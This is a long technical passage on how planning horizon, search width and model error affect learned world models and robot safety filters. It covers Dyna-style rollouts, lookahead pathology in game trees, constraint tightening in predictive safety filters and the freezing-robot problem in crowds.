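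A year earlier, Holland, Talvitie and Bowling (2018) separated the effect of rollout length from that of model error in *The Effect of Planning Shape on Dyna-style Planning in High-dimensional State Spaces*. Their program learned to play six Atari games and simulated 100 steps for every real one. They divided these steps into 100 rollouts of 1 step, 33 of 3, 10 of 10, 2 of 50 or 1 of 100, which kept the amount of simulated experience about the same.

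The first experiments used an exact copy of the game as the model. Single-step rollouts gave the worst results in every game, and in most games they were hardly better than training more often on the real data without a model. Longer rollouts did much better because they took the program into situations it had not yet experienced.

The team then replaced the exact copy with a neural network that had learned to predict the screen from recordings of expert play. Medium-length rollouts now worked best in most games. In Asterix, for example, 10-step rollouts scored higher than shorter or longer ones. The experiments were otherwise identical, so the change in the best length is good evidence that model error limits the useful length.

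In Space Invaders, the learned model gave no benefit over extra training on real data. It had trouble predicting the bullets, which are tiny on the screen and so add little to the average error that the network is trained to reduce. A safety check could have the same weakness, because a small object may be the most important thing in the scene.

### Planning horizons in recent world models

In these early experiments, the rollouts supplied practice data for a policy. Some newer systems, such as the one described in *HaM-World* (2026), use a world model to choose each action, which is closer to what a safety check does. The planner in *HaM-World* draws 128 candidate action sequences, simulates each one, and scores it by the predicted rewards plus an estimate of the reward still to come after the last step. It then draws new candidates around the best 16. After six rounds, the system carries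 out the first action of the resulting plan and plans again from the new state.

The planner normally looks 6 steps ahead. The experimenters took fully trained models and changed only the number of steps, on four simulated tasks. In Cartpole, a cart has to swing a pole upright. In Cheetah, a two-legged body has to run. In Finger, a robot finger has to spin an object, and in Reacher, an arm has to move its tip to a target. The table also shows the squared error of the model's rollouts, measured in its internal representation.

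| | Return at 6 steps | Best return (horizon) | Return at 20 steps | Change from 6 to 20 | Error at 3 steps | Error at 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 58.9 | 63.6 (12) | 61.7 | +5% | 0.77 | 7.30 |
| Cheetah | 184.4 | 196.2 (14) | 168.1 | −9% | 1.21 | 9.45 |
| Finger | 254.0 | 254.0 (6) | 36.0 | −86% | 0.72 | 11.55 |
| Reacher | 150.6 | 150.6 (6) | 126.0 | −16% | 1.28 | 14.05 |

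A moderately longer horizon helped on two tasks, but 20 steps reduced the return on three of the four and took 3.2 to 4.6 times as long to compute. The square root of the error figures in the table, which corresponds to distance, grew roughly three- to fourfold while the number of steps grew almost sevenfold. This is slower growth than in the L = 1 row of the bound. A planner can therefore fail badly at a long horizon even if its prediction error doesn't grow exponentially.

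The size of the error is also a poor guide to how much return is lost. Reacher had the largest error at 20 steps and lost 16 per cent of its return, while Finger had a smaller error and lost 86 per cent. This comparison is rough because each task has a separately trained model with its own internal scale.

Prediction error may not explain the whole drop. A 20-step plan contains more than three times as many actions as a 6-step plan, but the planner still drew only 128 candidates per round, so it searched a smaller share of the possible plans. The models had also trained on sequences of only 8 steps. Separately, a planner that picks the highest-scoring of many candidates tends to favour those whose scores the model overestimates.

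The same tests compared HaM-World with TD-MPC2, an established world model. At 3 steps, HaM-World's prediction error was lower on all four tasks, by a factor of about 2.6 to 6. But TD-MPC2's error hardly grew with further steps, and at 20 steps it was lower on all four. The two models have internal states of different sizes, so the exact crossover points mean little. Still, a designer who compares models at 3 steps may choose the wrong one for a check that looks 20 steps ahead.

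In *VIGOR*, Park, Myung and colleagues (2026) found a milder effect. They trained their system, which builds on TD-MPC2, with horizons of 3, 5 and 10 steps on two tasks, spinning an object with a robot finger and opening a door. The final returns were similar at all three horizons, but the system learned more slowly at the longer ones. Park and colleagues attribute the slower learning to compounding error, though they didn't test this separately.

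The two results are compatible. HaM-World's finger task failed at 20 steps, twice the longest horizon that Park and colleagues tried. Park and colleagues also retrained their system for each horizon, so the model was trained on rollouts as long as the planner's. HaM-World did not retrain its models this way. Retraining may therefore remove some of the harm from a longer horizon, but neither experiment isolates how much.

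### Long rollouts that stop when the model is uncertain

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) gives the strongest evidence in favour of long rollouts. In offline reinforcement learning, the algorithm learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't try anything out. The main danger is overestimating the value of actions that the recordings don't contain. Most methods respond by penalising unfamiliar actions and keeping rollouts short. Ni and colleagues' method, NEUBAY, drops the penalties and routinely uses rollouts of 64 to 512 steps.

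Long rollouts help here because of how the algorithm estimates the value of an action. It adds up the rewards that the model predicts over H steps, then adds its own current estimate Q of everything that comes later:

```
value = r(1) + γ·r(2) + … + γ^(H−1)·r(H) + γ^H · Q
```

The estimate Q is the term most prone to overestimation, and its weight is γ^H. With γ = 0.99, the weight is 0.95 after 5 steps, 0.53 after 64 and less than 0.01 after 512. Longer rollouts therefore shift weight from Q to the model's predicted rewards, which helps if those predictions are more accurate than Q.

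To keep the predictions accurate, NEUBAY trains several models on the same data and measures how much their predictions differ. The predictions tend to be similar in situations the data cover well and to differ elsewhere. When the difference exceeds a threshold, the rollout stops. Rollout length therefore varies with the state, and can reach hundreds of steps if the rollout stays in situations the data cover well. Ni and colleagues also start rollouts from states recorded at any point in a run, as Janner and colleagues did, and use a network design that limits error growth.

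On 33 standard datasets, NEUBAY performed about as well as the leading methods that use penalties, and it got the best results yet on 7. Its short-horizon versions failed because they severely overestimated the value of their actions. So compounding error doesn't rule out long rollouts in general. Janner and colleagues fixed the rollout lengths in their experiments in advance, and a fixed length has to suit the states where the model is worst as well as those where it is good.

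A safety check can use only part of this method. When a rollout stops early, NEUBAY uses Q for the remaining steps, and a moderate error in Q does limited harm. If a safety check stops its rollout at step 12 because the model's predictions have become uncertain, the rollout gives no information about a collision at step 13. The check still needs a terminal safe set or a reliable safety critic to determine whether to pass the action.

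### From reward to a safety verdict

These studies of rollout length and planning horizon all measured reward or game scores, and none counted false acceptances or false rejections. Some of their results, particularly those on how error grows, still apply to a safety check because they concern predicted states and don't depend on how the system uses those states.

The total variation argument of Janner and colleagues also limits how wrong a safety check's estimate can be. If the model's probabilities for the next state differ from the real ones by at most ε, on average over the states the policy visits, then its probability of any event within N steps, including a violation, is off by at most N·ε. For example, if ε is 0.001 and the check computes a 1 per cent chance of a violation, the real chance is at most 3 per cent for a horizon of 20 steps and at most 21 per cent for a horizon of 200.

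The horizons that best suit the theorem's reward bound, such as 11 or 69 steps, don't apply to a safety check and could be far too short or far too long for one. In the theorem, the benefit of an extra step declines smoothly with γ^k because later rewards count for less, but a safety check stops benefiting once the horizon covers the time the system needs to get out of danger, which was 2 seconds for the cart.

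A reward planner can also work with a less accurate model than a safety check can, because it only has to rank its options correctly. In 600 test situations with 64 candidate plans each, *HaM-World*'s model ranked the truly best plan first in only 33 per cent of cases, compared with 15 per cent for TD-MPC2, and HaM-World also had clearly higher returns. A safety check compares each plan with a fixed limit, so the predicted values must be accurate too. If a model overestimates the distance to a wall by half a metre for every plan, the ranking doesn't change, but the check will pass plans that end in a crash.

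Reward is also a sum over many steps, so one bad prediction usually changes it only a little, whereas a single step can decide whether a robot hits something. A reward planner that chooses a poor action can often recover one step later, when it measures the real state. Frequent replanning doesn't fully make up for prediction errors in a safety check, though. The cart with a 1-second horizon repeated its check at every step and still hit the wall.

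A fall in reward doesn't show which kind of mistake a safety check would make. The error bound doesn't either, because it limits the size of the error but not its direction. Suppose the cart's model has a one-step error of 1 centimetre, steps of 0.1 seconds and L = 1.1. At a horizon of 2 seconds, the predicted position can be off by 57 centimetres, so if the model predicts that the cart will stop a metre from the wall, it will stop in time. At 4 seconds, the position can be off by 4.4 metres, because a learned model may keep drifting after the real cart has stopped. The cart could then have hit the wall even though the model places it 4 metres short, or have stopped safely even though the model places it 4 metres beyond the wall.

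## Why a wider search can approve plans that are safe only in the model

Errors in a model can make a plan look safer or more dangerous than it is. But a check that searches many plans and needs only one that looks safe tends to find a plan that the errors make look safer than it is. A longer horizon gives the check many more plans to search.

### One safe-looking plan is enough

Suppose a robot is in a doomed state, from which no sequence of actions avoids a crash. Any action that the check passes there is a false acceptance. The check tries three actions at each step and passes an action if at least one plan appears to end in the terminal safe set. For any single plan, the model has a 0.1 per cent chance of wrongly predicting a safe ending, independently of the other plans. With a horizon of N steps there are 3^N plans, so the chance of a false acceptance is

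```
1 − 0.999^(3^N)
```

| Horizon | Plans | Chance of a false acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 9 | 0.9% |
| 5 steps | 243 | 22% |
| 8 steps | 6,561 | 99.9% |

The model is equally reliable in all three rows. The risk rises only because the check has more chances to find a mistake.

The example assumes that a long plan is as likely to look safe as a short one. In practice, each extra step gives the model another chance to predict the crash. But each step also triples the number of plans, so the expected number of unsafe plans that look safe still rises as long as more than a third of them go undetected at each step.

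The assumption of independence matters more. Two plans that share their first seven actions pass through the same predicted states and share the errors made there. If the 6,561 plans behaved like 100 independent ones, the chance of a false acceptance at 8 steps would be about 10 per cent. In the extreme case, where a single error such as a wall missing from the model makes either every plan look safe or none, the chance would stay at 0.1 per cent at any horizon. Correlated errors therefore weaken the effect of a longer horizon. They are also more likely to recur, because a check that misses the wall now will probably miss it again at the next step.

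The effect of a longer horizon depends on whether the check uses a terminal safe set. If it does and the model is exact, the accepted set B(N) grows with the horizon but stays inside the viability kernel K. With a wrong model, B(N) can extend beyond K. It still grows with the horizon if the known controller also keeps the simulated system inside the terminal set, so a longer horizon can then add false acceptances but can't remove any. Without a terminal safe set, the accepted set A(N) shrinks as the horizon grows, even with a wrong model, so a longer horizon with the same deterministic model and a complete search can't add false acceptances. But it can reject states inside K, which it never does with an exact model.

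Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, calculate how much this kind of selection flatters a plan. They treat the predicted cost of a plan as its real cost plus an error. Suppose a planner picks the lowest predicted cost among m plans that are about equally good, and the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The chosen plan then looks better than it is by about

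```
σ · √(2 · ln m)
```

The overestimate of safety is 3.4σ for 300 plans and 4.3σ for 9,000, so it grows slowly with the number of plans. But the number of plans can grow exponentially with the horizon. For a complete search over N steps with three actions per step, the formula gives about 1.5σ·√N, and compounding error also raises σ.

Even slow growth in the largest error can reverse a safety verdict. In the doomed state, a plan with a 0.1 per cent chance of looking safe misses the safety limit by about 3.1σ. Among 6,561 such plans, at least one will almost always have an error large enough to make it look safe.

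### When a plan must survive every disturbance

Some checks simulate several disturbances at each step, such as gusts of wind from different directions, and approve a plan only if it stays safe under every combination. The same arithmetic leads these checks to the opposite mistake of rejecting safe plans. With three disturbances per step, a plan of 8 steps has 6,561 possible futures. If the plan is safe but the model has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of wrongly predicting a crash in each future, the check rejects it 99.9 per cent of the time. With 2 steps, the check would reject a safe plan only 0.9 per cent of the time.

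Extra depth therefore makes false acceptance more likely if one good outcome is enough to pass the check, and false rejection more likely if one bad outcome is enough to fail it. Many checks combine the two by requiring some plan that survives every disturbance, so favourable errors can let a bad plan pass and unfavourable ones can eliminate good plans. Which effect is stronger depends on how many plans and disturbances the check simulates and how strongly their errors are correlated. Constraint tightening also reduces false acceptances, but it causes the check to reject some safe plans.

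### Planners that find the flaws in a world model

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, observed this selection in learned world models. In one task, Wall, an agent must pass through a door between two rooms to reach a place shown in a goal image. The planner searches in rounds like the one in *HaM-World*, but it draws 300 sequences of 25 actions each round, ranks them by how close their predicted outcomes are to the goal, and normally runs for 30 rounds. On 148 problems, the researchers ran the current plan in a simulator after every round.

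| Rounds of search | Plans that reached the goal |
|---|---|
| 11 | 56% |
| 30 | 39% |
| 60 | 28% |

Over the 30 rounds, the predicted distance to the goal kept falling while the real results got worse. The planner found a working plan for 122 of the problems at some point, but for 64 of these its final plan failed, because the model scored the failing plan better than the working one.

Tian and colleagues traced the problem to the training data, where the recorded positions showed the agent moving only half as far as it did in the images. The model learned to underestimate movement, so the search settled on actions that were too large. When they corrected the positions and trained the model further, the same planner succeeded on 82 per cent of the problems and failed on only 5 per cent of those it had previously solved. This is strong evidence that the flaw in the model caused the decline.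 The usual test of prediction accuracy hadn't revealed the flaw.

The predicted cost barely distinguished failed plans from successful ones, so a safety check that uses the same model as the planner may also miss plans that fail. Adding a small network raised success after 30 rounds from 39 to 76 per cent. The network estimates which actions would lead from one predicted state to the next, and the planner penalises plans whose actions don't match that estimate.

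Tian and colleagues kept the horizon fixed, so their result concerns the amount of search. They measured whether the agent reached a goal, not safety violations, but looking for a plan that reaches a goal in the model is much like looking for one that reaches a terminal safe set. The problem was common but far from universal. Of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, seven lost between 14 and 68 per cent of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost 8 per cent or less.

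Experiments by Jia and colleagues help explain the difference. They compared the plans that a search found with a plan known to work. On PushT, where a disc has to push a T-shaped block into position, the model usually predicted a lower cost for the working plan, but the search didn't find it. On Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks, the model predicted lower costs for the wrong plans. With one of the two world models they tested, the average predicted cost was 0.58 for working plans and 0.32 for the plans that the search chose.

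The researchers then made the search four times larger. On PushT, successes rose from 62 to 70 out of 96 with one world model and from 68 to 70 with the other. On Metaworld, the larger search lowered the predicted cost on 108 of 112 tasks, but successes fell from 45 to 43 with the first model and rose from 27 to 34 with the second, a rise that could be chance. When the researchers stored the PushT models' numbers at lower precision, most PushT failures also became cases where the model scored a wrong plan above a right one. A wider search therefore helps when the model's errors are small compared with the real differences between plans.

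Other recent results also favour more search or longer rollouts. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026), a single search through 9,000 sequences solved 67.4 per cent of Push-T episodes, while a planner that replanned several times but scored only 1,920 sequences in total solved 36.1 per cent. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) tested different rollout lengths for a planner that saw only the first image and then relied on its own predictions. The planner succeeded in 23 per cent of episodes with 5-step rollouts and 36 per cent with 30-step rollouts. When the goal is far away, a short rollout may not get close enough to show which plan is better, and this can matter more than the extra model error in a longer rollout.

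### The horizon as a control on overfitting

Jiang and colleagues attribute the harm from long horizons to overfitting. In statistics, a flexible formula can fit chance patterns in the data and then predict new cases badly. Similarly, a planner chooses the policy that looks best in a model estimated from limited data. If it has more policies to choose from, more of them will look good by chance.

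To make this precise, they fix the states, actions and rewards, and define Π(γ) as the set of policies that would be optimal at discount factor γ under at least one set of transition probabilities. They then prove three things:

1. At γ = 0, the set contains a single policy, which takes the highest immediate reward (assuming no ties).
2. If γ ≤ γ′, then Π(γ) is contained in Π(γ′), so a longer horizon never removes a policy.
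3. If the highest reward isn't available in every state, then for γ close enough to 1 the set contains at least |A|^(|S|−2) policies, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions.

With 10 states and 2 actions, the set therefore grows from one policy to at least 256 of the 1,024 possible ones.

The proof of the second claim uses a slower version of the system. Suppose a policy is optimal in the original system at γ = 0.5. At each step, the slower system stays where it is with probability about 0.89 and otherwise moves as the original would. A planner with γ = 0.9 ranks all policies in the slower system exactly as a planner with γ = 0.5 ranks them in the original. The policy is therefore optimal in the slower system at γ = 0.9, so it belongs to Π(0.9).

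Their Theorem 2 limits the planning loss, which is how far the chosen policy can fall short of the best one in the real system. Let γ_eval be the discount factor that measures real performance, γ the one used for planning, R the largest reward in one step, and n the number of times the data contain each action in each state. The planner knows the rewards, which are never negative, and estimates the transition probabilities. With probability at least 1 − δ,

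```
loss ≤   R · (γ_eval − γ) / ((1 − γ_eval) · (1 − γ))

       + 2R / (1 − γ)² · √( ln(2 · |S| · |A| · |Π(γ)| / δ) / (2n) )
```

The first term is the loss from looking less far ahead than the problem requires. It falls to zero as γ rises to γ_eval. The second term is the loss from planning with an estimated model. It rises with γ, partly because Π(γ) contains more policies, and shrinks as the data increase. The best horizon balances the two terms and gets longer with more data.

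The theorem's bound is too loose to identify the best γ. With γ_eval = 0.99 and R = 1, no policy can lose more than 100, yet the first term is already 90 at γ = 0.9. With 10 states, 2 actions and δ = 0.05, the second term at γ = 0.99 could exceed 100 unless the data contained at least about 270,000 samples of each action in each state.

The researchers tested the prediction on 1,000 random decision problems with 10 states, 2 actions and γ_eval = 0.99. Each action could lead to five of the ten states. For each problem, they generated 1,000 datasets of each size, with 5, 10, 20 or 50 runs per dataset and 10 random actions per run. They estimated a model from each dataset by counting, computed the best policy in that model for discount factors from 0 to 0.99, and measured how well each policy performed in the real problem.

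The average best discount factor rose with the amount of data but stayed below 0.65, even with 50 runs. A discount factor of 0.65 corresponds to a planning horizon of less than 3 steps, compared with 100 steps for the evaluation. In a similar test, the chosen policy's value in the estimated model kept improving as the discount factor rose, while its value in the real problem first improved and then declined. Tian and colleagues saw the same divergence when they lengthened the search.

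These horizons are short partly because of the kind of problem. When every action leads to one of five random states, the effects of a choice soon fade, whereas a cart that doesn't brake is still in danger many steps later. The experiment therefore supports the link between data and horizon but gives little evidence of how many steps a robot needs.

Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, relate the best horizon to the structure of the problem. They build on two quantities from earlier work:

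- Action variation measures how much the choice of action can change the probabilities of the next state. It ranges from 0, when actions have no influence, to 2.
- Value-function variation is the largest difference in value between two states under the best policy.

If either quantity is zero, a planner loses nothing by looking only one step ahead. Lefebvre and Durand prove a new bound on the planning loss in which small values of these quantities reduce both the loss from a short horizon and part of the loss from an inaccurate model. By this account, a robot near a wall has good reason to look further ahead, because braking and accelerating lead to very different states, and a collision may be unavoidable from one of them.

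The best horizon also depends on what the system can observe. Lefebvre and Durand generated 10,000 random problems with 10 states and merged states so that the planner could no longer tell them apart. When the planner could distinguish fewer states, the best policy tended to stop changing at a shorter horizon. They also trained networks to balance a pole on a simulated cart, with five discount factors and three levels of sensor noise. Without noise, the largest discount factor, 0.98, worked best. With moderate noise, a smaller one could do better, and with heavy noise no discount factor worked.

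### Lookahead pathology in game trees

A longer search can lead to worse decisions even when the model of the world is exact. A chess program has an exact model, the rules of the game, but it usually can't search to the end of the game. Instead, it uses a scoring rule to estimate how good each position is at its search limit. In minimax search, the program then works backwards from these scores, assuming that it will choose its own best move at each turn and that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for it.

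In 1980, Beal tried to show mathematically why scores computed by looking ahead are more reliable than the scoring rule itself, but in his simple model they were slightly less reliable. Nau independently found an infinite class of games in which deeper search makes the choice of move increasingly random unless the search reaches the end of the game. Researchers call this lookahead pathology.

Suppose each position in a game offers two moves, and a player in a winning position always has exactly one move that keeps the win. The scoring rule labels positions as won or lost and is wrong 10 per cent of the time, independently for each position. In a lost position, both moves lose, so one wrong label is enough to make the position look won. Searching one step ahead therefore raises the error rate for lost positions from 10 to 19 per cent, but lowers it for won positions only from 10 to 9 per cent.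 Over several steps, the increases outweigh the decreases.

| Search depth | Chance of choosing the winning move |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 3 | 83% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 7 | 64% |
| 9 | 57% |

Choosing at random would succeed half the time. The lost position works like the robot's doomed state, where a single favourable error is enough.

Deeper search can make choices worse even when the scoring rule becomes more accurate near the end of the game, as most scoring rules do. Nau (1982) tested this in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, using a game invented by Judea Pearl. The board is a grid of random ones and zeros. Players take turns cutting it in half and discarding one half, until a single square decides the winner. The scoring rule counts the remaining ones and becomes much more accurate towards the end. Deeper search tended to help with up to seven moves left, but with more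 moves left it increasingly often reduced the chance of a correct choice.

Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, brought the competing explanations together and identified three conditions that favour pathology:

- A high branching factor, meaning many moves per position, gives the search more opportunities to find a misjudged position.
- Low similarity between neighbouring positions means that the value of one position says little about the value of the next, so the search can't rely on a whole group of positions being good.
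- A coarse scoring rule, with few possible scores, can't distinguish a narrow advantage from a decisive one.

In *Pathology in Minimax Searching* (2007), Kaluža, Luštrek and colleagues had varied all three together and found effects in the same directions. Nau and colleagues also found pathological situations in two chess endgames, in a modified version of the board game kalah, and in the 8-puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle with no opponent.

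In *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) studied a newer method that grows its search tree one position at a time and averages the scores it finds. It concentrates on promising moves, and an exploration setting determines how often it tries the others. In their artificial games, one move from each winning position is guaranteed to preserve the win, and the "critical rate" is the chance that any other move throws it away. They generated 500 games for each combination of settings and compared searches of 10 to 100,000 steps.

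At a critical rate of 1, where all moves but one lose, more search eventually led to worse decisions at every setting tested. At 0.9, this happened mainly when positions had many moves and the search explored a lot. At 0.5, it almost disappeared. The scoring rule had many possible values, so more search can worsen decisions even when scores aren't coarse.

Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that the method can fail even with a perfect scoring rule, if the critical rate is 1 and the exploration setting is high enough to make it search all moves evenly. Far down the tree, winning positions are then equally common below a good move and a bad one, so averaging them hides the difference between the moves. With two moves per position, for example, two thirds of the positions at that depth, an even number of moves below either move, are wins for the player whose turn it is. This problem is separate from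 selection for favourable errors, and it doesn't affect a check that looks for a single safe plan.

Jiang and colleagues found a milder version of this problem with the same family of methods in RockSample, a planning problem with known rules. An intermediate search depth always worked best, and the best depth increased as they raised the number of simulated futures from 5,000 to 100,000. Here the error came from sampling too few of the possible futures.

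Chess programs mostly benefit from deeper search, and neighbouring positions in chess tend to be similar. A player who is a rook ahead is usually still ahead a few moves later. Good scoring rules also make fine distinctions, and some lines end early in checkmate, which the program recognises without error. But chess isn't especially forgiving. Nguyen and Ramanujan estimated that 40 to 50 per cent of the chess positions they sampled had a critical rate above 0.9. Later in the game, most positions had critical rates close to 0 or 1, so chess can have pathological stretches even though deeper search generally helps.

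A robot in open space has the same advantages as a chess program. Nearby states are about equally safe, and a check can measure the distance to an obstacle in centimetres. In a cluttered room, a slight change in steering decides whether the robot passes through a gap or hits a post. The three conditions suggest more caution there, especially if the check considers many possible actions and judges the last state only as safe or unsafe.

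## How safety margins grow until no plan passes

Constraint tightening adds a safety margin to the check to allow for model error. The check surrounds each predicted state with a region that contains every state the real system might be in at that step. A plan passes only if the whole region meets the constraints at every step. Engineers call the sequence of regions a tube because it encloses the predicted path.

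Let R(i) be the set of possible prediction errors at step i, and X the set of allowed states. The predicted state at step i must then lie in the tightened set

```
X(i) = { x : x + e ∈ X for every e in R(i) }
```

If prediction errors build up, R(i) grows with i and X(i) shrinks. Once R(i) is wider than X, the tightened set is empty and no predicted state can pass. Every check that looks that far ahead is then infeasible, even if the real system is in no danger and the margins can prevent false acceptances at a shorter horizon.

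### A vehicle in a corridor

Suppose a vehicle drives along the middle of a straight corridor, with 1 metre of free space on each side. The model's prediction of sideways acceleration can be wrong by up to 0.5 m/s², perhaps because the floor slopes or a wheel is slightly out of line. If the plan is a fixed list of steering commands, a constant error of this size moves the vehicle sideways by

```
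½ · 0.5 · T² = 0.25 · T² metres
```

after T seconds. At 2 seconds the possible drift is 1 metre either way, which fills the corridor. Every check beyond 2 seconds is infeasible, whatever steering commands it tries. With only 0.5 metres of free space on each side, the limit is 1.4 seconds.

These are false rejections, because the real vehicle would notice the drift and steer back. The plan can include this reaction. Let e be the vehicle's sideways distance from its planned path, e′ its sideways speed relative to the path, and w the unknown acceleration error. Suppose the vehicle corrects its steering by −e − 2e′, which pulls it back towards the path and damps the motion. The distance then obeys

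```
e″ = −e − 2e′ + w,     |w| ≤ 0.5
```

and its largest possible value after T seconds is 0.5 · (1 − (1 + T) · exp(−T)) metres. This never reaches 0.5 metres, so the check can pass at any horizon, even in the narrower corridor.

| Horizon | Possible drift, fixed steering plan | Possible drift, plan with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.25 m | 0.13 m |
| 1.4 s | 0.49 m | 0.20 m |
| 2 s | 1.00 m | 0.30 m |
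| 4 s | 4.00 m | 0.45 m |
| 10 s | 25.00 m | 0.50 m |

Feedback uses some of the available steering. In the worst case, when the error pushes the vehicle one way for a long time and then reverses for 2 seconds, the correction reaches about 0.64 m/s². The plan must leave that much sideways acceleration unused. If the vehicle can accelerate sideways at 2 m/s², the planned path can use only 1.36 m/s², so the check will reject a swerve that needs 1.5 m/s² even though the vehicle could usually manage it. A stronger correction, −4e − 4e′, narrows the tube to 0.125 metres with the same reserve of 0.64 m/s², but it reacts more strongly to sensor noise and delays.

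A fixed plan can also leave no usable horizon. If this vehicle needs 2 seconds to stop, like the earlier cart, and every plan must end at a standstill, the horizon must be at least 2 seconds, but drift limits it to 1.4 seconds in the narrower corridor.

### Open-loop and feedback plans

Control engineers call a fixed list of actions an open-loop plan. A feedback plan consists of a first action and, for each later step, a rule that chooses the action based on the state the system has reached. Kerrigan and Maciejowski (2004), in *Feedback min-max model predictive control using a single linear program*, judge open-loop plans too conservative in general, because the open-loop approach often finds far fewer feasible paths than exist. The survey *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the same reason as the corridor example, which is that an open-loop prediction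 leaves out the feedback that will counteract noise in the real environment.

A rule can be any function of the state, and no computer can search through all functions. Mayne (2015), in *Robust and Stochastic MPC*, describes the usual compromise, in which the designer chooses some functions in advance and the optimiser only sets their weights. According to the survey, choosing the best feedback gains (the 1 and 2 in the corridor's correction) is still a highly nonconvex problem, even for linear systems, so an optimiser can get stuck on a poor solution. Making each action depend linearly on past disturbances instead gives an equivalent problem without this difficulty, but with more variables.

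Scokaert and Mayne proposed another method in 1998. The optimiser plans a separate list of actions for every sequence of extreme disturbances. Two lists must contain the same actions for as long as their disturbances have been the same, since otherwise the plan would rely on knowing the future. Kerrigan and Maciejowski explain that, for a linear model with a convex cost and disturbance limits made of flat faces, protecting against the extreme sequences also protects against every sequence in between.

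The number of extreme sequences typically grows exponentially with the horizon. In the corridor, the acceleration error has two extremes, +0.5 and −0.5 m/s², so a plan of 10 steps needs 1,024 lists, one for each sequence, and a plan of 20 steps needs 1,048,576. A longer horizon therefore makes a full feedback check too slow, just as it makes an open-loop check too cautious. As a compromise, the corridor's fixed correction rule keeps the tube narrow with little computation, but it reserves more steering than the best possible rule would.

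### Tightening in the predictive safety filter

The uncertain version of the predictive safety filter also relies on feedback. Wabersich and Zeilinger assume that some feedback rule can shrink the distance between the system and its plan by a factor r at every step, with r between 0 and 1. The filter doesn't need to know the rule, only that one exists. At step i of the plan, it gives up a share m(i) of the allowed range:

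```
m(0)   = 0
m(i+1) = m(i) + c · r^i

so m(i) = c · (1 − r^i) / (1 − r)
```

The designer chooses c, which determines how much model error the filter can tolerate. The filter shrinks the limits on states and actions, and the terminal safe set, by the same share. It also limits the model's uncertainty at each planned state, and this limit tightens in the same way, so the distant part of a plan has to stay where the model's uncertainty is lower.

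If the model error is small enough, the formula ensures that the rest of the old plan, with feedback corrections, still meets the constraints one time step later. By then, step i+1 of the old plan has become step i of the remaining plan. Model error has pushed the system off the plan, but feedback can shrink this deviation to r^i times its original size after i more steps. The margin at step i is smaller than the margin at step i+1 by c · r^i, which leaves room for the remaining deviation.

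In the first version of the pendulum experiment, the angle had to stay between −60 and 185 degrees, and the filter looked 20 steps ahead. Wabersich and Zeilinger chose c = 0.02 and r ≈ 0.995 using simulations. The table also applies their formula to other horizons.

| Step | Share given up | Allowed angles | Terminal safe set, if the plan ends here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | −60° to 185° | −30° to 30° |
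| 10 | 20% | −48° to 149° | −24° to 24° |
| 20 | 38% | −37° to 114° | −19° to 19° |
| 40 | 73% | −16° to 51° | −8° to 8° |
| 57 | 99% | −0.4° to 1.2° | −0.2° to 0.2° |
| 58 | over 100% | none | none |

With these settings, a filter with a horizon of 58 steps or more would reject every plan from every state, even with the pendulum hanging motionless. With an exact model, a longer horizon can only enlarge the set of states from which the filter finds a plan. With tightening, the set can grow at first, because the extra steps give the pendulum time to return, and then shrink to nothing. The tightened range would remain non-empty at every horizon only if c were below 0.005, a quarter of its value in these settings. The filter could then guarantee safety only with a more accurate model.

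The margin also depends on a bound on the model error, which the designer rarely knows. Designers often estimate the largest disturbance from data and multiply it by a safety factor. Gruber and Althoff argue in *Scalable Robust Safety Filter with Unknown Disturbance Set* that nobody knows how to choose a factor that ensures safety for all time without being too cautious. In the corridor, a factor of 1.5 would reduce the open-loop limit from 2 seconds to 1.6, widen the feedback tube to 0.75 metres and raise the steering reserve to 0.95 m/s².

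One safety filter starts with the smallest disturbance set that explains the training data. When a new measurement falls outside the set, the filter updates its model, backup controller and safe set while the system is running. The margin grows only in response to such measurements, so it may be too small until one arrives.

### The freezing robot

A robot in a crowd has to allow for uncertainty about people's movements as well as its own. Trautman and Krause describe the "freezing robot" problem in *Unfreezing the robot* (2010). Once the robot's surroundings are complex enough, its planner classifies every path forward as unsafe. The robot then stops or makes needless detours, although a safe path usually exists.

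Growing safety margins are one possible reason a longer horizon can make the check worse. A simple predictor assumes that each person will keep walking at the same velocity, with some random variation. The region where the person might be widens with each predicted step, and within a few seconds the regions of a dozen people can fill a room, leaving no plan that passes. Some researchers therefore built more accurate models of how individuals walk. Others kept the predicted spread small and constant, reasoning that the robot would soon measure everyone's position again.

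Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that narrower predictions are not enough. Even if the robot knew exactly where everyone was going to walk, each additional person in a fixed area would take up free space, so in a dense enough crowd the best remaining path would be a bad one. Uncertainty could only make it worse. For example, a row of people walking shoulder to shoulder leaves no gap even if the prediction is perfect. People get through such crowds because they make room for one another, which a model that predicts each person separately leaves out. The open-loop plan in the corridor has a similar flaw, but it leaves out the robot's own reactions rather than other people's.

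Trautman and Krause's answer was to predict the robot and the people together. The model starts with a separate probability distribution over paths for each person and for the robot. It then multiplies the probability of each combination of paths by a factor for every pair and every time step:

```
1 − α · exp( −d² / (2h²) )
```

Here d is the distance between the two, and h sets how much room they keep. The parameter α, between 0.9 and 0.99 in the experiments, sets how strongly the model reduces the probability of close encounters. Combinations in which everyone gives way a little become the most probable. The robot finds the most probable combination, takes the first step of its own path in that combination, and repeats the calculation with new measurements.

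Trautman rejected the simpler assumption that people always give way to the robot, because it would make the robot aggressive. In the joint model, the person and the robot both adjust. If the person keeps coming, the measurements eventually outweigh the expectation of cooperation, and the robot goes around them.

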